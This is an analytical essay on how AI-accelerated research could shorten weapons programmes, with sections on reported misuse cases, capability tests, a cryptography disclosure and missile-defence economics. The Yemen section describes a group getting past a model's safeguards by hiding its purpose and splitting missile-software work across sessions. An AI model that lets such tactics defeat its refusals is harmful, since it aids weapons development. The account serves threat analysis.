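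AI could help by getting more technologies ready beforehand. But engineers show that a technology is ready by operating a prototype in realistic conditions, and GAO has found that moving up even one step on the nine-step readiness scale can take several years.

How long a weapon takes to develop also depends on rules and priorities. The US Navy began developing the Polaris submarine missile in 1956 and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in November 1960. It saved time by cutting open an attack submarine already under construction and inserting a missile section. A frightened government could again accept more risk, spend more and adapt existing hardware. The United States takes twelve years in peacetime under its present rules, but another country, or the United States in an emergency, might need much less.

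New software for a weapon already in service can avoid most of the remaining delays, because the factory has already built the weapon and the crew already knows how to use it. The US Army plans to keep adding software to its new air-defence radar throughout the radar's life, to fix faults and counter new threats. The Space Force's satellite agency keeps copies of its satellites on the ground, where it tests updates before sending them to the satellites in orbit.

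Even so, software development can be very slow. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites, and its acquisition chief then recommended cancelling it. Problems with the F-35 fighter's software have delayed the StormBreaker guided bomb on that aircraft by two years, and may delay it by another two. Ownership can also be an obstacle. The US Navy had no right to inspect or change the software in its large Orca underwater drone, so it had to rely on Boeing.

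### Which capabilities could arrive first

The table ranks capabilities by how long a new one might take to enter service without faster research. The figures for satellites, missiles and submarines draw on schedules in GAO reports. The others are rough estimates.

| Capability | Time to first service | What usually takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools and software changes | Days to months | Getting access to the target, testing, approval |
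| Better processing for existing sensors | Months to two years | Collecting data, trials with real equipment |
| Small drones | Months to two years | Production and training |
| A batch of satellites | About five years | Parts, launches, checks in orbit |
| A new missile | About nine years | Flight tests, certification, production |
| A new class of submarine | Ten to twenty years | Shipyard work |

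Development times vary more for drones than for any other group. Small drones use commercial parts, and their makers can change a design within weeks. The Orca is an underwater drone the size of a small submarine. Its first prototype arrived about five years late because its builder had trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect its equipment at depth.

Satellites can enter service sooner than new missiles because the United States now buys them in batches, each with modest improvements. The Space Force's satellite agency signed agreements in December 2025 for its third batch of missile-tracking satellites and plans to start launching them in the spring of 2029. An earlier batch of communications satellites took more than a year after its first launch to become operational, so the table gives five years. A constellation may need several batches, and shortages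 can delay all of them. Slow deliveries of laser communication terminals helped delay the first batch of tracking satellites by 13 months.

The nine-year figure for missiles comes from two programmes. The LRSO entered development in about 2021 and should reach initial capability in November 2030. The Navy's new nuclear cruise missile programme formally started in December 2025, and Congress has ordered it to reach initial capability by September 2034. The Navy programme received an extra $2 billion to speed it up, but its managers still call the schedule aggressive.

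The Columbia-class submarine is taking longer than either. The first boat, begun in 2020, is at least 18 months late. Delivery is now expected in March 2029 and service in October 2030. The shipbuilders hope to deliver it over a year earlier by finishing the sections at a yard with spare workers. But a hull has less room for workers as it fills with equipment, so adding workers helps only up to a point.

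AI would widen the relative gap between the top and bottom of the table. Suppose a one-year project to improve sonar processing is 90 percent desk work, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project would then take about ten weeks. If a 15-year submarine project is 20 percent desk work, it would still take more than 12 years with the same speedup. The first military effects of faster research are therefore likely to come from better use of equipment that countries already own.

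That equipment also sets a limit, since better processing cannot recover sounds from parts of the ocean where a navy has no sensors. The US Navy wants new surveillance ships to tow its underwater listening equipment. In last year's budget request, it expected the first ship in July 2031, four years later than it had expected in the previous request. In January 2026, the basic design was only about 20 percent complete.

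### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues argue that AI will speed up science so much that slow weapons programmes fall out of step with it. Planners can build a submarine to last for decades if they can roughly predict what science will make possible in that time, but the researchers expect such predictions to fail.

A hypothetical analyst in 2010 or 2015, forecasting from past trends, would have expected much slower scientific progress than AI has since made possible. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best structure predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, until the 2070s. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 stable inorganic compounds a year, so they would have needed about 160 years to find the nearly 400,000 that AI identified.

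These are good reasons to distrust forecasts based on old trends, but they are weaker evidence about how soon a weapon will be in service. After a computer predicts that a compound will be stable, chemists still have to make it, find out whether it is useful as armour, and learn to produce it in quantity. So the analyst might have been wrong by a century about when so many compounds would be known, but by only a few years about when the next tank would enter service.

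An attacker's weapons also have to be tested and manufactured, so if both sides speed up equally, the defender may be no worse off. Suppose an attacker needs *A* years to field a weapon, and the defender notices *D* years after the attacker starts and then needs *R* years to field a response. The defender is exposed for *D* + *R* − *A* years. If both programmes take 12 years and the defender notices after 4, the exposure lasts 4 years. If AI cuts both programmes to 7.5 years and the defender still notices after 4, the exposure is still 4 years. If AI shortens only the attacker's programme, the exposure grows to 8.5 years.

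The defender is also vulnerable when the threat is one of the quick developments at the top of the table and the response is one of the slow ones at the bottom. If an attacker needs one year to improve its sensor processing, and the defender notices only when the new system is in use, the defender is exposed for as long as its response takes. That could be many years if the only answer is a new submarine, or a few months if a change in tactics or software is enough.

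Before governments respond to a new weapon, they have to decide that a response is necessary. Chan and colleagues note that understanding a new technology and working out how to respond already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up along with AI.

A rival's slow testing and production cannot protect a weapon throughout a long service life. The US Navy's Columbia-class submarines should serve until 2084. If a rival discovered a practical way to find submarines in 2030 and took 12 years to field it, the system would be ready in 2042, 42 years before the class is due to retire. Faster desk work might bring that forward to 2037 or 2038. The Navy would need a response well before it retired the submarines in either case, but the faster schedule would give it four or five fewer years to find one.

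## What AI has already done in weapons and other strategic research

The estimates of cost and time so far depend on assumptions about how much of a weapons programme is desk work. Several projects that became public in 2026 provide a partial check. Most involve software or mathematics, and in the only known test firing, the weapon appears to have failed.

### Missile software in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on three missile programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic did not name the group. According to Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced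 Weapons With AI* (2026), the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control the territory.

The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once and managed them like a small engineering team. One copy wrote code for steering and stabilising the missiles, another did research, and another reviewed the code.

The group fired the guided rocket, but the test seems to have gone wrong, because within hours the group asked Claude what had happened. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that none of them revealed the whole plan. Anthropic banned the accounts, passed information to governments and other companies, and has since added filters for requests about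 weapons. The group kept some of what it had gained, because before the ban it had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

It is hard to judge how much difference Claude made. Anthropic could see the software work but little of the rest of the programme, and nobody knows how far the group would have got without AI. In all the weapons-software cases Anthropic described, the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. In a short comment, *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier said he expects more cases like this because AI spreads expertise to more people. One reader replied that student rocket clubs already build comparable control systems without AI.

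The case matters most for groups that can get hardware but cannot hire specialists. The Houthis have relied heavily on Iranian designs and parts for their longer-range missiles. If they could write their own guidance software, they would depend less on Iran, which would then have less influence over how they used the missiles. They would still need motors, propellant, a workshop and many more test flights. A small nuclear state might gain more than an armed group, since it already has factories and test ranges but may be short of programmers.

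None of this threatens the second-strike capability of a large nuclear power, but it could make regional wars more dangerous and enable more groups to start them.

### How well models write weapons software

Anthropic published test results in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day it described the Yemen case. In one test, a model had to write software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. It got twelve launches per trial. After each launch, it received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a real flight and could change its code before the next one.

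The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches. Its hit rate fell to 47 percent when the vehicle was moving at road speed, 30 percent when the speed also varied and there were objects beside the road, and 8 percent when the vehicle was a dull colour. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20 percent of 540 launches.

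These rates include the early launches, when the model was still trying different approaches, so its final program may have performed better than the average. All the tests were simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing can replace hardware tests for a weapon that has to work in battle, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment still limits what a group can build.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit the parked vehicle on 15 percent of launches and scored 1.6 percent overall, far behind Opus 5. But Kimi K3's developer cannot ban someone who runs it on their own computer, so a group like the one in Yemen would have less to fear from being caught.

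Anthropic also tested AI models on intelligence work. Claude Mythos Preview estimated where 6,000 outdoor photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres, and placed about 24 percent of them within one kilometre. The best human players of a similar game had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they saw different pictures. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, but it placed 17 percent within one kilometre. The test used social media photographs. Anthropic has not yet tested the different problem of finding a military target in open country within minutes.

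Opus 5 was the best at drone software, while the Mythos models were the best at working out where photographs were taken. This slightly weakens Pruet and colleagues' argument that the group that reaches one threshold first may well be first to reach many. But the broad pattern still held, since Kimi K3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 were behind on both tasks.

### Chinese and Russian projects

Three of the six weapons cases that Anthropic described involved users in China. One user was developing a weapon to intercept torpedoes and had Claude draft the specification for its fire-control system, which aims the weapon and determines when it fires. Claude also helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, parts of the software and a test plan. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to criticise it as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism to improve the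 next draft. Anthropic thinks the user worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the navy, but could not identify the company.

This gives some support to Pimpale's view that AI can take over much of the compliance work in defence. Anthropic judged that Claude had shortened the paperwork and the usual cycle of human reviews, but did not say by how much. There is no sign that the navy approved the proposal or that anyone built the weapon.

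Another Chinese user built a program for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences, with about 16 modules, and took it through 12 versions. The program modelled American missile-defence systems, including Patriot and THAAD. Midway through the project, the user changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The program's estimates could be only as accurate as the user's information about the radars. The user had connected the program to another AI model on an internal network, so Anthropic's ban may not have stopped the work.

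The last of the three was collecting intelligence on foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or lasers. The user, who led a team of three, wanted to work out who supplied the parts, how one of the weapons worked and how to counter it. Claude helped compile a 23-page report for senior officials. Military staffs have always done this kind of research, and the advantage of using AI is that a small team can now cover more.

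In 2023, the South China Morning Post reported on a paper by engineers at the China Ship Design and Research Centre, which designs warships. They wrote that an AI tool had laid out a ship's electrical systems in one day, a job that would have taken designers about 300 days. The speedup was on one task, so it does not mean the ship would enter service 300 days sooner.

In one of the two Russian cases, freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The drones were meant to choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision, so AI was helping to develop a weapon that would itself use AI. Anthropic thinks the freelancers were not part of the Russian state, though they claimed to have state funding. In the other case, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude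 to find intermediaries for European goods that sanctions kept out of Russia. This was administrative work, but weapons programmes depend on it to get parts.

Countries can also use AI to steal research. Anthropic described a hacking group that used AI at every stage of its operations and whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete development software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was designed and who supplied its parts. If such thefts become easier, a country behind in weapons research could catch up sooner, and a lead in automated research would be worth less.

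These cases come from Anthropic's observation of its own users, and the company chose the most notable ones. They show what some users tried, but not how common such work is. Work by government laboratories that run models on their own computers would not appear in a report like this.

### American laboratories and the Pentagon

American programmes disclose more about their plans than about their results. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories. But Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos wrote that year that the defence establishment could make little use of such models. An agreement to install a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed weapons design.

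The largest American plan is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models so that researchers can use them together. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. A month after the order, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The mission covers energy and basic science as well as national security, so even if it reached its goal, we would not know how much faster weapons research had become.

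The Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in June and July 2025. The contracts covered many kinds of work, and spending on each was capped at $200 million.

There are fewer measured results. The nuclear laboratories' Aires Tide flight-test vehicle is the clearest example in hardware, although 3D printing accounts for an unknown part of the time saved. In software, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 18 real flaws in widely used programs, in addition to those the organisers had planted. The average task cost about $152. The contest was about defending civilian software, but a weapons maker could use the same methods to check its code before a test flight, and an attacker could use them to look for flaws to exploit.

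### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most strategically important result so far is in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

AI had already found attacks on cryptography that summer, but they had less practical importance. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two in July, neither of which affected any system in use. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data.

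On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers, in which an internal Claude model studied lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards. These standards should resist both future quantum computers and today's machines. One paper described a new quantum attack on the standards, while the other three supported the security of lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security levels, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). A billion machines that had each performed a billion billion operations a second since the beginning of the universe would have completed fewer than 2¹⁵⁰. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but does not know whether it could ever become practical.

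The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a separate discovery and affect systems that people use now. The companies did not name the algorithms, but *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the problem is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Web browsers, messaging services and banking apps depend on this method to agree on secret keys over an open line and to check who signed a message. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

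**The official reaction.** The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It urged operators of those networks to move faster to post-quantum methods and to build systems in which they can quickly replace one algorithm with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies supported the call. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies told the public that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

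These messages confused even specialists. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Later that day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

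Bitcoin had fallen sharply by the end of the week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official telling people they did not need to hoard food. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

Unlike a missile, an attack on cryptography can be developed without a factory or a test range, because researchers can check the mathematics on a computer. An attacker still has to intercept messages and pay for the computing. Few people know how much computing is needed, because the companies are withholding their methods. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and described it as a matter for national security, which suggests that an attack takes the resources of a state.

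Defenders will need much longer to respond. Suppose a rival had found the same weakness by the time of the NSA's warning and could use it at once. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their cryptography in the first half of 2027, so they would be exposed for up to seven months. Britain's timetable gives operators of its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, so those that used all the time allowed would be exposed for about four years. Some are already safe, since post-quantum encryption protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. But new encryption cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded, and some of those could still be damaging in ten years.

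No public evidence connects the weakness to the systems that carry nuclear launch orders. Those networks are secret and have other protections. A government that could read its rival's military messages might learn where the rival's forces were or how ready they were, even if it could not interfere with a launch order.

The episode also shows how a lead in AI research can become a lead in intelligence gathering. If the newspaper's dates are right, at least a month passed between the discovery and the public warning. There is no evidence that the United States used that time to read anyone's messages, but China and Russia cannot be sure. They may also wonder what other discoveries American companies have reported privately.

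On the other hand, the lead was short. A second American company had the result within weeks or months, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Public disclosure also helped America's rivals, because every country can adopt the new standards. The United States could have kept the discovery secret and tried to exploit it, but it chose to warn people, perhaps because its own economy depends on the same cryptography. It might choose differently with a discovery that threatened only its rivals.

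### Which stages have public evidence

The table compares these cases with the stages of a weapons programme.

| Stage | Public evidence of AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| Specifications and proposals | Drafts for the Chinese anti-torpedo weapon |
| Software and simulation | Projects in Yemen, China and Russia; Anthropic's drone tests |
| Ground tests of hardware | Russian drone software loaded onto circuit boards |
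| Flight tests | One apparent failure in Yemen; an American test vehicle |
| Official certification | Draft documents only |
| Production in quantity | None in these cases |
| Training crews and entering service | None in these cases |

Most of the evidence is about desk work, and almost none is about the stages that usually take longest. The cases don't show how much sooner any weapon will enter service, and none of them involves a new nuclear warhead, a missile interceptor or a way to find submarines.

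Secret programmes may have gone further. A government could hide much of its progress in software and simulation, because this work leaves few traces outside a data centre. It would have more trouble hiding a series of missile flights or a factory large enough to produce thousands of interceptors, so the lack of public evidence is more informative about testing and production than about design.

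## How automated research could change missile defence

Retaliation deters an attacker only if some of the missiles fired back would get through. A country that could shoot down nearly all of them would have much less to fear from its rival, however well the rival hid its missile submarines. The United States has been trying to build such a defence for more than 65 years. It has spent about $400 billion, mostly on stopping intercontinental missiles, without showing that any system would work against a realistic attack, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

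Pimpale thinks automated research could change missile defence because the obstacle has been the cost of building enough interceptors, not the physics. Cost is one obstacle, but interceptors also have only minutes to work and can fail to distinguish decoys from warheads. Cheaper engineering helps less with those problems.

### Three chances to stop a missile

An interceptor is a missile or space vehicle built to destroy an incoming missile or warhead. Modern American interceptors against long-range missiles carry a "kill vehicle", which steers itself into the target and destroys it by the force of the collision. A defender can attempt an interception in any of the three phases of a missile's flight.

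During the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Their bright exhaust is easy to see, the missile has not yet released any decoys, and one hit can stop all of its warheads. But interceptors have little time to reach it. The American Physical Society calculates that an interceptor based on land, a ship or an aircraft must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the point of interception, fly at 5 kilometres per second or more, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. Such interceptors cannot reach missiles launched from silos deep inside Russia or China, so planners want interceptors in orbit. A rival can make boost-phase defence harder by using missiles that burn out sooner or by launching many at once. Even a successful hit may leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall short and explode in a friendly country.

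In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender the most time, and a few bases can cover a whole country. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system that now protects the continental United States from intercontinental missiles, works in this phase, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Its great weakness is decoys, because space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one. A balloon can therefore travel alongside a warhead throughout this phase, together with spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation. A rival could also set off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind the defender's radars and infrared sensors.

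The terminal phase, in which the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts about a minute or less. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. The interceptor must therefore be very fast and based very close to the place it defends. In the 1960s the United States developed Sprint, a missile that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Even so, a large city might have needed several Sprint batteries, and defending the whole country this way would have been extremely expensive.

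Recent successes against shorter-range missiles are a poor guide to how well defences would work against intercontinental ones. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, about half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. That was good enough because the warheads were conventional and most of the targets were air bases. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive more than twice as fast, and a single one could kill a million people in a large city.

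### How many interceptors a shield needs

A simple model shows why a nearly perfect defence needs so many interceptors. Suppose each interceptor hits with probability *p*, and the defender fires *n* of them at each of *W* warheads. All *n* miss a particular warhead with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that no warhead gets through is therefore:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ᵂ

Pimpale puts a GMD interceptor's chance of hitting a warhead at 55 percent. Four interceptors would stop a single warhead about 96 percent of the time, close to the 97 percent that President Trump claimed in 2017. But at four interceptors per warhead, the chance of stopping every warhead would be only 66 percent in an attack with 10 warheads and 1.5 percent in an attack with 100. On average, about four of the 100 would get through.

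To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 100 warheads, the defender would need about 10 interceptors for each, or 1,000 altogether. The present 44 interceptors are enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads, and a single missile submarine can carry many times that number of warheads.

A defender with time for a second round could use fewer interceptors. If it fired five at each warhead, checked which warheads had survived, and then fired five more at each survivor, it would use about 510 on average and have the same chance of success as firing all 1,000 at once. AI could help to judge quickly whether a shot had hit. But debris from the first round would make that harder, and some attacks would leave no time for a second round.

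The formula also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. But interceptors of the same design have the same sensors and software and depend on the same radars, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other nine. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the rival has a decoy that defeats the whole system. The 1,000 interceptors would then have an 87 percent chance of stopping every warhead, down from about 97 percent, and buying more interceptors could not raise it above 90 percent.

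Automated research could reduce this risk by making it affordable to develop two or three kinds of kill vehicle, with different sensors and separately written software. Designers would have to make sure that the kinds really were different, because if one AI model produced all of them, they might contain the same mistake.

### What cheaper interceptors would buy

In 2011, the head of the US Missile Defense Agency testified that a GMD interceptor cost $70 million. At that price, 1,000 would cost $70 billion. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the price to about $3 million, which would reduce the total to about $3 billion.

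The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

That example assumes one interceptor per missile, but a defender that wants to stop every missile needs several for each. The table shows the cost per warhead of countering a 100-warhead attack with a 95 percent chance that none gets through.

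| Chance that one interceptor hits | Interceptors per warhead | Cost per warhead at $70 million each | Cost per warhead at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 10 | $700 million | $30 million |
| 80 percent | 5 | $350 million | $15 million |
| 90 percent | 4 | $280 million | $12 million |

Suppose a rival can add a warhead, with its share of a missile and launcher, for $30 million. At today's hit rate, the cost-exchange ratio would fall from about 23:1 against the defender to 1:1. If better software also raised the hit rate to 90 percent, the defender would spend less than half as much as the rival. Software is a reasonable place to look for this improvement, since the present kill vehicle designs date from the 1990s and testing a kill vehicle costs much less than testing a whole interceptor.

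These figures exclude the silos. Each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and Pimpale accepts that AI would do little to reduce that cost, which goes mostly on materials and manual labour. With a silo for every interceptor, countering one warhead at the present hit rate would cost $240 million even if the interceptors cost only $3 million each, a cost ratio of 8 to 1 against the defender. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to spread the cost of construction.

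The $3 million forecast is also optimistic. Pimpale starts from Rocket Lab's Electron, a small rocket that cost the company about $5.7 million per launch in 2024, including salaries and research. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of an interceptor's rocket to $1 million or $2 million, and to produce similar savings on the kill vehicle. But Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, put the price of a recent GMD kill vehicle at about $60 million in today's money. The kill vehicle would have to become at least 30 times cheaper to fit Pimpale's total. The price of the SM-3 Block IIA, a smaller interceptor that the United States buys regularly, recently rose from about $27 million to almost $30 million.

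Much of the possible saving does not depend on AI. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already make a GMD interceptor for $17.5 million, about a quarter of the present price. The company that built the interceptor's rocket also makes a space launcher that costs more than four times as much per kilogram to orbit as SpaceX's Falcon 9. If AI then made the interceptor two or three times cheaper, it would cost $6 million to $9 million. Countering each warhead would cost $60 million to $90 million, excluding silos, or two to three times what the rival spent. That ratio would be far better for the defender than 23 to 1, but it would still favour the rival.

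Putting several kill vehicles on each rocket could help more, because the warheads from one missile follow similar paths and a single rocket could target several of them. An earlier American programme studied kill vehicles weighing as little as 10 pounds, far less than a warhead. Pimpale considers it highly likely that improved interceptors could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. At a 55 percent hit rate, that would take about 3,500 kill vehicles, or about 350 rockets carrying ten each. However, a rocket that failed would lose all ten, so the defender would have to spread the kill vehicles aimed at each warhead over several rockets.

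The United States already plans for its Next Generation Interceptor to carry several kill vehicles. The interceptor could enter service in 2030 at the earliest, according to an article from the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

### Decoys and missing data

Cheaper interceptors help much less if the defender cannot tell decoys from warheads, because it then has to shoot at both. If each of 100 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defender would face 1,000 objects and need 10,000 interceptors, ten for each object. These would cost $700 billion at the 2011 price and $30 billion at Pimpale's. If a decoy cost the rival $1 million, the defender would have to spend $30 million to counter it, even with the cheaper interceptors.

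AI seems well suited to telling warheads from decoys. An automated system could combine radar and infrared measurements, follow hundreds of objects at once and look for small differences in how they move or cool. Researchers could use AI to write and compare thousands of methods for doing this, but they would need good sensor recordings to test the methods on, as they would for identifying submarines.

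But Lalwani and Winter-Levy object that a defender lacks reliable data on enemy decoys with which to train its AI. The defender can watch a rival's flight tests from a distance, but it may not learn which object was the warhead, and the rival can keep its best decoys for a war. Tests against American decoys would reveal little about how well the system recognises a rival's. Simulations have the same weakness, because their designers have to guess which decoys the rival would use.

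Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the American Physical Society study, is another prominent sceptic. The study contrasts missile defence with civilian research, which usually has a fixed problem to solve. A missile defence has to work against adversaries who study it and change their weapons to defeat it. AI's success in predicting protein structures, which is a fixed problem, is therefore less encouraging for missile defence than it looks.

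The physicists' study concluded that American defences had little ability to stop even North Korea's missiles and probably would not improve much within 15 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* adds that the United States could not readily or cheaply expand the midcourse system. The physicists' study first appeared in January 2022, before AI systems did much engineering, and the society revised it in February 2025. The study is stronger evidence about the physics of interception than about what interceptors will cost in the 2030s.

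The best way around missing data is to measure something that a decoy cannot easily imitate. Pimpale favours doing this with lasers. A pulse would vaporise a thin layer of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object the other way. The push would slightly change the course of a light decoy but hardly affect a heavy warhead. The defender would not need to know in advance what the decoys looked like. A rival could make heavier decoys, but its missiles could then carry fewer warheads.

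Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt solid-state laser in 2023. Pimpale thinks AI could speed up this kind of research because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground. In the 1980s, the United States studied several ways of using energy beams to identify decoys, but none reached production. A working system would have to find and hit many small, distant objects in space, then measure tiny changes in their paths, within about 20 minutes. Automated research could improve the optics and the aiming software, but only tests in space would show whether the whole system worked.

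AI could also help defenders find their own weaknesses. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended giving outside laboratories full knowledge of the missile defence programme so that they could challenge it. AI could do some of this work cheaply by inventing thousands of decoys and checking which ones fooled the defence in simulation. The defenders could then fix the faults they found, though they would not know whether the rival had found others.

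### Interceptors in orbit

The best-known plan to avoid the decoy problem was Brilliant Pebbles, first proposed in 1987. Small interceptors orbiting the earth would have attacked missiles in the boost phase, before the missiles could release decoys. Each interceptor would have sat inside a satellite called a "life jacket" that provided power and protection. The first plans called for 10,000 interceptors and a later version for 4,600, but the programme ended in 1993 without deploying any.

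Such a system needs far more interceptors than it would ever fire, because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. It crosses the area in a few minutes and spends most of its time over oceans and other countries. Engineers call the number of interceptors in orbit for each one in range the "absentee ratio". Lair and colleagues estimate the size of a constellation with a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. Its main result is:

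interceptors in orbit = missiles launched together × (area the satellites pass over ÷ area one interceptor can reach in time)

The silo field at Hami in western China, for example, has 110 silos. Lair and colleagues assume that the missiles there burn for about 190 seconds. If the defender needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and order an attack, an interceptor has 160 seconds to fly. At 4 kilometres per second it can travel 640 kilometres, and an allowance for the size of the silo field raises this to 665. It can cover a circle of about 1.4 million square kilometres. Interceptors in orbits that reach Hami's latitude pass over about 345 million square kilometres of the earth's surface, so only about one in 250 will be close enough at any moment. The defender therefore needs about 27,300 in orbit to have one for each of the 110 missiles, and twice as many to have two for each.

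Salvos from one place are a problem because interceptors elsewhere in the world cannot help. If the rival adds one missile at Hami, the defender has to add about 250 satellites so that one more is always nearby. If the rival instead launched a few missiles from widely separated places, different parts of the constellation could intercept them, and the defender would need far fewer satellites.

Pimpale applies the same reasoning to a surviving submarine. If stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten launched from the same place would take 100,000. That estimate may be too high for a submarine that fires one missile a minute, because each satellite moves about 460 kilometres between launches, bringing new interceptors into range. Several submarines firing together would be closer to the worst case.

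Automated research could reduce the number of satellites needed for missile defence by shortening the delay before an interceptor starts its attack. Lair and colleagues estimate that cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation needed against missiles from the Hami silos from about 33,000 satellites to 23,000. A shorter delay matters even more against missiles that burn quickly. Stopping four hypothetical North Korean missiles with a 100-second burn would require about 3,800 interceptors instead of 9,100. But a 15-second delay would leave no time for a person to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

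Interceptors that fly at 6 kilometres per second would reduce the Hami constellation to about 12,500 satellites, but Lair and colleagues find that the total cost would hardly change. Each satellite would weigh more than 1,800 kilograms instead of about 700, mostly because of the larger rocket and the fuel. AI might find lighter materials or a more efficient engine, but extra speed would still require much more fuel.

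The rival can also reduce the time available by using missiles that burn for less time. If the missiles at Hami burned for 100 seconds, the same method would give a constellation of about 130,000 interceptors with a 30-second delay. Missiles that burn for longer are easier to stop. Lair and colleagues estimate that about 2,600 interceptors would be enough to stop 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles, which they assume burn for 245 seconds. But that estimate includes interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missiles could already have released many of their warheads.

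### Could 100,000 interceptors cost $20 billion?

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost about $20 billion, which is less than the United States spends on defence in ten days. Each interceptor would weigh about 1,000 kilograms. A reusable rocket such as SpaceX's Starship might carry it to orbit for $100 per kilogram, or $100,000, and AI and mass production might reduce the cost of building it to $100,000, for a total of $200,000 per interceptor.

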